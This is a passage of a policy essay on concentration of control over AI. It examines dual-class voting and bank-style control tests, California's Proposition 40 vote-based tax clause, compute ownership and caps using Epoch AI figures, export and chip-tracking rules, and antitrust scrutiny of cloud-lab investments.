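- An investor has 10% to 15% of the votes and supplies at least 5%.
- An investor has 15% to 25% of the votes and supplies at least 2%.
- An investor owns a third or more of the bank's total equity, even if most of it carries no vote.

This approach suits AI because an investor can also be a developer's main supplier of computing power, as the large cloud companies are. But the test only identifies who has control, so the law must also set consequences. A company that controls a bank, for example, must accept federal supervision and stay out of most other industries. The 1956 Act applies to companies and many trusts, while a separate law deals with individuals, so a version for AI would have to cover founders explicitly.

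### What unequal votes do to companies

Studies of American companies mostly find that investors have reason to worry when insiders' share of the votes exceeds their share of the profits. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, found that a dual-class company's value rose with insiders' share of the profits and fell with their share of the votes. Masulis, Wang and Xie identified some of the reasons in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009). As the gap between the two shares widened, chief executives earned more and made more acquisitions that reduced their company's value, and capital spending added less to shareholders' wealth. The finding on capital spending is the most relevant to AI, because a founder with secure votes can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers over investors' objections.

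The disadvantage seems to build up over time. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared dual-class companies with similar companies with one class of shares. The dual-class companies were worth more when they went public, but on average the advantage disappeared within six to nine years. In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared about 150 dual-class companies, some with an expiry date on the founders' extra votes and some without. The two groups had similar valuations soon after listing, but after seven years the companies without an expiry date traded at a substantial discount.

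A plausible explanation is that a founder's judgment is most valuable early on, and that investors later have no way to remove a founder whose judgment has declined. But companies choose their own rules, and founders who accept an expiry date may be more confident or have investors who bargain harder. Either difference could affect the share price. Few companies in these samples are as large as Meta or Alphabet, which have both been very profitable under founder control. The studies also measure only value to shareholders, and a company could earn high returns for its investors while using its models in ways that harm everyone else.

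### California's attempt to tax votes as ownership

Proposition 40, California's proposed 5% billionaire tax, included a clause that would have raised the tax on people whose share of a business's votes exceeded their share of its ownership. According to the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, for interests in a business "that confer voting or other direct control rights," the percentage that the taxpayer owned "shall be presumed to be not less than" the taxpayer's percentage of those rights.

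Take a private AI company with 100 million shares. The founder has 3 million shares with ten votes each, other investors have 70 million with one vote each, and employees have 27 million with none. The founder owns 3% of the company but casts 30 million of its 100 million votes. Suppose investors valued the company at $100 billion in a recent funding round. The measure normally valued private companies by a formula based on their accounts: book value plus 7.5 times average yearly profit. That would have produced a low figure for a young company with losses, but the measure also said that a company could not normally be worth less than in a funding round within the previous two years. The founder's tax would depend heavily on which percentage applied:

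| | Based on shares | Based on votes |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the company | 3% | 30% |
| Taxable value | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax at 5% | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| Tax as a share of the founder's real stake | 5% | 50% |

The last row is 5% multiplied by the ratio of votes to shares. If that ratio were above 20, the tax would be more than the stake is worth.

If the founder sold half their shares to pay $1.5 billion, and the sold shares became one-vote shares, the founder's votes would fall from 30% to about 17%. Selling shares to pay $150 million would leave almost 29%. If the founder instead gave up the extra votes before the valuation date, December 31, 2026, they would have 4.1% of the votes and owe about $205 million. Keeping the ten-vote shares would therefore cost nearly $1.3 billion. On this reading, the clause worked as a penalty on unequal votes, although the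 measure's stated purpose was to raise money for health care, education and food.

The founder had ways to delay or reduce the tax. Someone with few publicly traded assets could postpone the tax on private ones until taking money out of them. Anyone could pay in five yearly installments, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance. The founder could also replace the presumption with a certified appraisal if there was "clear and convincing evidence" that the presumption substantially overstated the percentage owned. A share register showing that the founder owned 3 million of 100 million shares would seem to be such evidence.

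It was less clear whether the clause applied to founders of listed companies. The measure valued "publicly traded" assets at their market price and exempted them from the presumption. Meta's Class A shares trade on an exchange, but its Class B shares do not. In *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, Walczak argued that the plain wording put shares like Class B under the presumption. He doubted that the appraisal would help much, because taxpayers faced penalties of up to 40% of any underpayment and appraisers up to 4%. Four law and economics professors called this reading of the measure false in an expert memo, which TaxProf Blog's *Galle et al.: Expert Report on Valuation of Controlling Shares* (2026) summarizes.

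The professors had the stronger practical argument. The measure's definition of a publicly traded asset included anything whose value the state tax board found "readily ascertainable" by similar means. A Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so its sale price is easy to find. Walczak himself thought the board might well take this view, but the measure left the decision to the board. Fortune put Zuckerberg's potential bill at $12 billion, based on his 13% stake in Meta. Using his share of the votes would have raised it to about $54 billion.

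The tax board never had to decide, because voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.9% to 47.1% in the count on November 9, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). The main opposition committee raised more than $333 million, over $100 million of it from Brin. The union that sponsored the tax plans to try again in 2028, LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports. Proposition 42, which would add a ban on new taxes on financial assets to the state constitution, led the same count with 51.7%, though the Associated Press had not yet called the result. If it passes, any future wealth tax would first need another constitutional amendment.

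A legislature could apply the idea without a wealth tax by charging a company a yearly fee that rises with the gap between its controller's share of votes and share of ownership. The fee would not require valuing the founder's fortune, and the founder could not escape it by moving to another state.

### Votes as protection for a safety mission

The best argument for unequal votes at an AI company is that investors may punish caution. If holding back a risky model for six months would cost a company $5 billion in profit, directors who answer to ordinary shareholders might fear losing their seats. A founder with 13.5% of the company would bear only $675 million of the loss and could not be outvoted. Trustees with no shares would lose no money. Equal votes would remove this protection, and an expiry date on unequal votes could remove it just as the company's models became most dangerous.

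But by the same arithmetic, a controlling founder has less reason to avoid reckless gambles, because he bears only a small part of the losses if they fail. Unequal votes protect whatever the holder wants, and the holder can change his mind. Musk founded xAI as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good, but CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped that status in 2024. In its proxy statement, Meta's board defends Zuckerberg's votes as a way to help the company focus on the long term, not as a safeguard.

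One advantage of giving control to a trust rather than a founder is that its members do not profit from a faster release. But legal power may not be enough. On November 17, 2023, the charity board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had not said that the dispute was about safety, so this was an imperfect test, but it showed that a board with full legal authority to act can still lose because it depends on people who can leave.

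Trustees can also be wrong, and hardly anyone outside can correct them. Anthropic's trustees choose their successors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce the company's public purpose, so a user or a neighbor of a data center cannot. The OpenAI Foundation is somewhat easier to challenge from outside, because state attorneys general can go to court over a charity's conduct.

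Much of the protection would survive if the special votes covered fewer decisions. Ordinary shareholders could elect the directors, while a trust could veto the release of a model or the sale of its weights, much as Britain can veto the sale of Rolls-Royce's reactor business. The committee that can halt an OpenAI release already has a power of this kind. Investors could still replace directors who ran the business badly, though they could also choose directors who would hide risks from the trust or underfund its safety staff. A trust that appoints some of the directors has a better chance of noticing, which is a reason to let it keep a few board seats along with its veto. This does not justify giving one founder a permanent majority on every question.

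## 2019–2026: Counting and capping computing power

A rule about votes affects who directs a company, but not how many chips it may have. A cap on compute would apply whether a founder, a trust or ordinary shareholders were in charge.

Interest in regulating compute grew out of research on how AI improves. In 2019, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. The next year, OpenAI researchers reported that a language model's errors fall at a predictable rate as developers use more compute to train it. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) trace how American officials came to treat compute as a proxy for how advanced and dangerous a model is. They consider this a mistake, but this assumption shaped much of the later regulation, including the October 2022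 US export controls on advanced chips.

### Why chips are easier to govern than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the general case for using compute to govern AI. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and others at universities and policy institutes. They start from the problem that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models cheaply, while chips are physical objects. They point to four properties:

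- **Detectable.** Large-scale AI needs thousands of specialized chips, usually in big data centers that draw a great deal of power.
- **Excludable.** A seller can refuse to deliver a chip, and a government can stop it at a border.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one runs.
- **Made by few suppliers.** A handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits.

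Governments could use these properties in three ways. The first is visibility. They could require cloud providers and developers to report large training runs, and an international registry could record who has which chips. The second is allocation, which means changing who gets compute. A government could steer chips toward beneficial research, spread them more evenly within a country or between countries, slow the whole field down, or pool chips in one joint project. The third is enforcement. Manufacturers could build chips that link up only in limited numbers, or a risky training run could require the consent of several parties.

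Sastry and colleagues did not all agree on which of these measures would be desirable. Most of the measures concern safety or national security. Only redistributing compute within a country directly concerns the concentration of compute in private hands. It depends on visibility, since no one can enforce a cap without knowing how much compute each company has.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute rules can themselves centralize power. An agency that decides which companies may have a million chips has more influence over AI than most of those companies do. It could reward political allies or take the chips for the government's own use, and a joint project would put the largest stock of compute in a single institution. They therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, using compute limits only for risks that governments must prevent in advance, reviewing the limits periodically,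 and attaching legal safeguards to each control. These precautions would help keep the rules from expanding beyond their original purpose, but a government that wanted to abuse a cap would have a motive to weaken them.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit is imperfect because a chip's usefulness also depends on the task.

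Google owned the most AI computing power, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these came from chips Google designed itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers.

Outsiders have to infer many of these figures. Nvidia does not publish what each customer buys, but it has said that its largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among companies, then checks the result against the companies' capital spending. A regulator could instead demand the purchase records.

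### Why the owner is often not the user

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Companies that own hardware may leave much of it to others. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

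Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately what five leading labs used for research, training and inference (running finished models) in December 2025. The ranges show where Epoch thinks the true figure lies with 90% probability. The last two columns follow from the medians:

| Lab | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
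|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 2,219 |

The range is narrowest for SpaceXAI, whose large data centers in Memphis are comparatively easy to study. It is widest for Google DeepMind, because Epoch does not know how Google splits its chips between the lab and everything else.

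A data center may be in a different country from the company that owns or uses it. American hyperscalers build data centers abroad, and Chinese companies rent compute outside China. Even the owner can be unclear, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, because outside investors own part of some data centers named after an AI company, and lenders may hold the equipment as collateral. A government that wants to limit compute has to decide which of these parties the limit applies to.

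### Whom a 20% cap would bind

The last column of the table adds up to a concentration index of about 2,200, calculated the way the FCC did for mobile carriers. Five equal labs would score 2,000, so these five are almost evenly matched. But the index depends on which companies it includes. Measured against the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide, the same five labs would contribute only about 325 points, because much of the world's AI compute goes to other users.

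The choice of total matters just as much for a cap. Suppose that a law let no company have more than 20% of AI compute:

| Whose compute counts | 20% of what | Companies over the cap at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's | All AI chips sold, about 20 million H100-equivalents | Google, with about 25% |
| The user's | All AI chips in operation, about 16 million | None; OpenAI had about 11% |
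| The user's | The five labs' combined 6.1 million | OpenAI, with 28%, and Google DeepMind, with 26% |

Microsoft was probably below the ownership cap too. It bought about 21% of Nvidia's data-center products by value. Even if Nvidia had supplied every chip in the world except Google's own, Microsoft would have had roughly 17% of the total.

To comply with the ownership cap, Google could sell a million H100-equivalents, or it could wait until everyone else's holdings had grown from 15 million to 20 million, when its own 5 million would be 20% of the total. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace the wait would be about three months. After that, Google could expand as fast as the rest of the industry, because a percentage cap limits a company's share of computing power but not the amount it owns.

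A fixed cap of 4 million H100-equivalents would start at the same level but quickly become more restrictive. If every company's holdings tripled in a year, Meta's would grow from about 2.3 million to 6.9 million and exceed the cap too, even though its share of the total had not changed. Regulators would have to keep raising the cap, as carriers once pressed the FCC to do with the spectrum cap.

A 20% cap on each lab's share of the five labs' combined computing power would also be odd, because all five could comply only if they had exactly equal amounts or a sixth lab were added to the count. Which labs exceeded the cap would also depend on uncertain estimates. With Google DeepMind at the bottom of Epoch's range and the other labs at their medians, DeepMind's share would be 18%, under the cap, and Anthropic's would be 21%, over it.

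A cap on users' shares of world compute has no effect yet, but it might soon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025 and reported that its compute had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's tripled. If both growth rates continued, OpenAI's share would pass 20% within one to two and a half years.

### One lease and two answers

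In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal would not change who owns the chips, but based on December 2025 figures, the Colossus 1 lease alone would raise Anthropic's share of the five labs' compute from 19% to 24%, cut SpaceXAI's from 10% to 5%, and raise the concentration index from about 2,220 to 2,360.

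An ownership cap would miss this shift. A cap that counted only the chips a company uses itself would let it accumulate any number of chips as long as it rented them out, even though it could raise the rent or refuse to renew a lease.

A legislature could avoid both gaps by counting each chip twice, once for the owner and once for the user. The FCC similarly attributed the same radio spectrum to both a carrier and its large shareholders. Under such a rule, Colossus 1 would count toward both SpaceX's total and Anthropic's. Cloud companies would then need to know who their large customers are and whether several of them belong to the same group.

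### The closest the United States came to a cap

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The White House wrote in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government wanted to ensure "the world's AI runs on American rails" and to keep the technology from moving offshore.

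The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, kept nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips. China, Russia and about twenty other destinations remained effectively under embargo. Most countries, including Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the European Union, received quotas.

Each country in the middle group could import chips whose total processing performance added up to 790 million from 2025 to 2027, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the quota came to roughly 50,000 H100s. Colossus 1 has six times that much computing power. Above the quota, the Bureau would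 normally refuse a license.

Large companies from the United States and its allies could avoid the country quotas by applying for a general authorization. The authorization came with limits on where a company could keep its compute. Gibson Dunn, a law firm, found no precedent for them in US export regulations. For an American company with 5 million H100-equivalents, they would have worked out as follows:

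| Location | Limit on the company's total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 2,500,000 |
| Everywhere outside the United States and the eighteen allies | At most 25% | At most 1,250,000 |
| Any one country in the middle group | At most 7% | At most 350,000 |

The percentages covered all the AI compute owned by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so the company could not avoid them by putting chips in a new affiliate. The applicant had to own the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) acknowledged that different companies might own a data center's building, own its chips, provide its security and use it.

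None of these limits capped a company's total size. A company at the 25% limit could add 100,000 chips in middle-group countries if it also added 300,000 in the United States or allied countries. The rule also favored the largest companies over their smaller foreign competitors. A hyperscaler with 5 million H100-equivalents could install 350,000 in a single middle-group country, seven times what all buyers without a special authorization could together import there in three years. Local data-center companies could apply for authorizations too, but the Bureau set their allowances to keep them about a year behind the clusters that the most advanced models would need.

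The rule took effect at once, but companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it. Days before that date, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. The Bureau told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Commerce Department said the rule burdened American industry and damaged diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration loosened controls further by approving sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

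The country quotas and location limits were therefore never really tested. The episode shows that a government can write a compute limit with workable units, rules on affiliates and a named party to hold responsible. It also shows that such a limit has little protection when an agency can drop it by announcement. Gupta and Reddie think the rule was short-lived because officials never defined its purpose precisely. They argue that without agreement on what harm the rule would prevent, the debate turned into bargaining over industrial advantage.

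### Limits on single training runs

Other proposals limit how much compute a developer may use to train one model, however many chips it has. Developers measure training compute in operations:

**training operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds**

An H100 might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, well below its peak speed. At that rate, 29,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

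President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Diffusion rule used the same threshold to determine which model weights needed an export license. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties above 10²⁵ operations. None of these thresholds prohibits training a larger model.

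Some people have called for actual limits on training. In March 2023 an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. That same month the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should cap the compute anyone may use for training and lower the cap as training methods improve. Both proposals aimed to slow the development of the most advanced AI, whoever built it, rather than to even out power among companies.

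A limit on training runs would serve that second purpose poorly. With all the compute Epoch attributes to it, OpenAI could perform 10²⁶ training operations in less than two days. If a law forbade larger runs, OpenAI could still train many models of the permitted size, and it could test far more ideas and run many more copies of the resulting models than a small lab could. The limit would help smaller labs by stopping the richest lab from building a model they could not afford to match, but it would not reduce the richest lab's total compute.

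Gupta and Reddie object that thresholds also fail at their intended purpose. Chinese developers trained two leading models, DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large, on chips that complied with US export controls. Ukraine's army uses small models on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200, far below any threshold, while a very large model may have no military use. Gupta and Reddie would rather test what systems can do and regulate the dangerous ones.

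This is persuasive for weapons, where one small, specialized system can do a great deal of damage, but less so for economic control. A company that can run ten million AI workers has power that a company with the same model and a thousand workers lacks, and compute is a reasonable measure of the difference. Gupta and Reddie's concern about large companies applies in both cases, though. They argue that if compliance depends on data centers that only a few firms own, those firms gain influence over what regulators measure and which risks regulators take seriously. Large firms can also afford reporting and secure facilities more easily than a university lab can.

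A government could instead ration compute by quota, for example by issuing permits for a fixed number of H100-equivalents and letting companies trade them. Trading would move chips to the companies that valued them most, but it would also let the richest companies buy up the permits. A quota meant to spread control would therefore also need a limit on how many permits one company could hold. If the government issued too few permits, they would become too expensive for newcomers to enter.

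### Tracking chips after the sale

American lawmakers are closer to requiring companies to track chips than to capping them. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in Congress that May, would have the Commerce Department set standards for mechanisms that show where advanced chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the vote as 42 to 0.

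Under the bill, companies might have to accept inspections, attest to where their chips are, or have the chips answer location signals called pings. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The chip also needs a secure digital key so that another machine cannot answer in its place.

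The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The company's later actions support his account. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that specialized cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

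On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures for the annual defense bill, as noted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. They consist of three bills, none of which was yet law on December 5:

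- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

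The tracking bill provides information but no means of control. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. The clause protects buyers from sudden shutdowns by the US government, but it also rules out the remote enforcement that Sastry and colleagues discuss.

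More important for concentration, the tracking covers only exports, so most of the hyperscalers' compute could stay in the United States without appearing in the records. Location data also doesn't show who is using a chip, since one lab after another can rent it while it stays in the same rack. For a domestic cap, a yearly register of owners and large customers would be more useful than location pings.

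### Smuggled, spread-out and cheaper compute

Smuggling is a serious problem for export controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, whom Epoch AI cites, estimated with wide uncertainty that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips to China in 2024. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips were reaching China illegally. But Epoch doubts that smuggling adds up to the millions of chips China would need to catch up with the hyperscalers. Smuggling would also do little to undermine a domestic cap, because a hyperscaler would struggle to hide a million chips from its own auditors, electricity suppliers and staff. It would be more likely to evade the cap through affiliates, leases and friendly partners, all of which a rule can address.

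Spreading a training run over several sites could get around some technical limits. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that eight groups of chips could train a language model together while exchanging data 500 times less often than usual, with no loss of quality in their experiments. As such methods improve, restricting how many chips can communicate at high speed will limit the size of training runs less. Inspectors might also see five data centers each perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations without realizing that together they had trained one model at the 10²⁶ threshold. A cap on the total computing power a company owns or rents would avoid this problem, because it counts chips wherever they are.

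Falling costs are harder to deal with. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark drops about 13-fold a year. Chips improve in value for money by only about 30% a year, by Epoch's estimate, which explains a small part of that drop. The remaining improvement is roughly tenfold, so a task that takes 1,000 chips one year might take about 100 the next. A fixed cap could not hold a company's abilities at their present level for long, and a threshold for dangerous models would soon let through models as capable as the ones it was written to stop. Yudkowsky's falling ceiling would address this, but it would have to fall very fast.

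A cap on each company's share of computing power holds up better as methods improve. If a new method makes every company ten times as efficient, one with 20% of the computing power still has 20%. But a company that kept the method secret could gain a large lead without adding any chips.

### What a cap would cost

Opponents can fairly argue that AI benefits from scale, so dividing the chips would waste some of them. For model quality alone the loss looks small. In the scaling law that OpenAI's researchers published in 2020, a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. If Google cut a training run by a fifth, as it would have to cut its holdings under the 20% ownership cap, the error would rise by only about 1%:

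**(1 / 0.8)^0.05 = 1.011**

The same formula implies that the cut would hardly reduce the quality of Google's best model, so it would do little for rivals that compete on quality. The cap would affect quantity more, because with a fifth less compute, Google could run a fifth fewer copies of the same model, or a fifth fewer experiments. A new lab that bought the million H100-equivalents Google gave up would probably spend much of its first year training models similar to Google's existing ones.

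A cap could hurt the public more than the company. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 on research and training and the other half on serving about a billion users, according to Epoch AI. A lab that reached its cap would have to choose between the two. It might well keep its research going and raise prices or turn customers away. It would then have the same power to build advanced AI, but fewer people could use its products. A legislature could cap research compute separately, but the same chips can be used for both, so inspectors would need to monitor what each data center was running. Sastry and colleagues warn that oversight of compute can expose personal data and trade secrets.

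## 2023–2026: Antitrust and utility rules for cloud and AI companies

A cap on compute would need a new law, but competition law is already in force. Since 2023, agencies in the United States, Britain and the European Union have used it to examine the companies that own AI chips or invest in AI labs. It restricts how a company treats its competitors and customers, but mostly does not restrict a company just for having grown very large.

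### What competition law can reach

American and European laws cover much the same conduct:

| Conduct | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers and share purchases | Clayton Act, section 7 | Merger Regulation |
| Agreements that restrict competition | Sherman Act, section 1 | Treaty, Article 101 |
| Exclusion or exploitation by one powerful company | Sherman Act, section 2 | Treaty, Article 102 |

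None of these laws caps a company's size. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished unlawful monopolization from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident." A company that buys five million chips with its own profits has usually not broken any of these laws.

The laws on powerful companies also apply only to those with a high share of some market. In the 1945 case against the aluminum maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. EU courts presume that a company with 50% is dominant. Google's quarter of the world's AI compute is well below either level. Nvidia is the clearest candidate in AI. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) cites estimates that Nvidia had 80%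 to 95% of the market for AI graphics chips.

Computing power that a company uses itself is harder to include in an antitrust market. Courts define a market by asking what customers would buy instead if the price rose, and the computing a lab does on its own chips has no customers and no price. But Judge Learned Hand counted the aluminum that Alcoa used in its own factories, because it affected demand for the metal that others sold. A court could similarly count Google's own chips when judging its power in cloud computing.

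Suppose a company has 30% of the world's compute and uses all of it to run a model that only its own staff may use. The company doesn't sell the model, so it isn't overcharging anyone for it. If the staff use the model to take over the market for some drug or software product, antitrust agencies could examine that market, but they would have no obvious way to object to the company's stock of compute.

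### Stakes that escape merger review

The Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares if the purchase may substantially reduce competition. But US agencies usually learn about deals from notices that buyers must file, and the filing rules count only voting shares. EU merger review normally applies only if the buyer gains control and at least two of the companies have large sales in Europe, which a young lab may not have.

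The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, looked at three large investments in AI labs and found that it could not review any of them as a merger:

- **Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024).** Anthropic's British sales were too small.
- **Google and Anthropic (November 2024).** Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025).** Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not gone on to gain control.

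The Microsoft decision shows how a company can deepen its influence over several years without any single step that triggers a review.

### Why a rival lab would struggle in court

American courts have made several kinds of antitrust claim hard to win, even against a dominant company. Narechania and Sitaraman, law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, discuss the ones most relevant to AI.

Predatory pricing is selling below cost to drive out a competitor. A plaintiff must show that the seller was likely to recover its losses later through higher prices. A cloud company that sells compute cheaply to win customers may not raise its prices until years later, after the competitor is gone.

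In a price squeeze, a company overcharges its competitors for something they need. Suppose a cloud owner charges a rival lab $8 for the computing behind each batch of requests. The rival has $2 of other costs, so it must charge its customers at least $10 to break even. The cloud owner's lab sells the same service for $9. The computing costs the owner $4, so with the same $2 of other costs it earns $3 a batch. The rival would lose $1 a batch if it matched that price.

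In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected such a claim by internet companies, which said that AT&T charged them too much for wholesale access to its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell them wholesale access, so it had no duty to offer terms that let them compete. In the example, the $9 price is also well above the owner's $6 cost, so it isn't predatory. European law is stricter, since the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that a squeeze by a dominant company can be an abuse in itself.

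A rival could also argue that the cloud is an essential facility. Under that doctrine, a monopolist must share something that competitors need and cannot reasonably build themselves, if sharing is feasible. The Supreme Court has never adopted the doctrine, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it warned that forced sharing may discourage investment. A lab that rents from several clouds would also struggle to show that any one of them is essential.

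Courts also tend to look for harm in higher prices, lower output or worse quality. The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling about 13-fold a year, so a plaintiff would have to prove that it should have fallen faster.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The study covered three partnerships, with these publicly reported investments:

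| Investor | AI developer | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13.75 billion |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | $2.55 billion |

In return, the cloud companies received large ownership stakes or rights to profits, along with a share of certain revenues. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no votes. Some agreements gave the investor other forms of influence, such as consultation rights, a role on the board, or exclusive or preferential treatment. Some of the companies recognized in internal documents that the investor might eventually buy the whole lab.

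The labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud, which the FTC staff call "circular spending." Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab, which must spend $4 billion of it on that company's cloud. If the computing costs $2.5 billion to provide, the investor's net outlay is:

**$5 billion − $4 billion + $2.5 billion = $3.5 billion**

The cloud company gets shares priced at $5 billion for $3.5 billion and reports $4 billion of revenue. The lab gets computing power it badly needs, often at a discount. A competing cloud company has to persuade the lab to drop commitments it has already made, and perhaps to rewrite software for different chips.

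The deals also gave the investors information that other companies could not get. Depending on the deal, this included technical details of models, the lab's finances and figures on its customers. Some deals also let the investor and the lab place engineers with each other. The FTC staff warned that the three investors, which all develop their own AI models, could use this information to compete with their partners, or could limit other labs' access to computing power. The staff did not find that the investors had done either, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

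Republican commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak supported the report only in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later. The law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) that the report's significance under the Trump administration was uncertain.

### Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI

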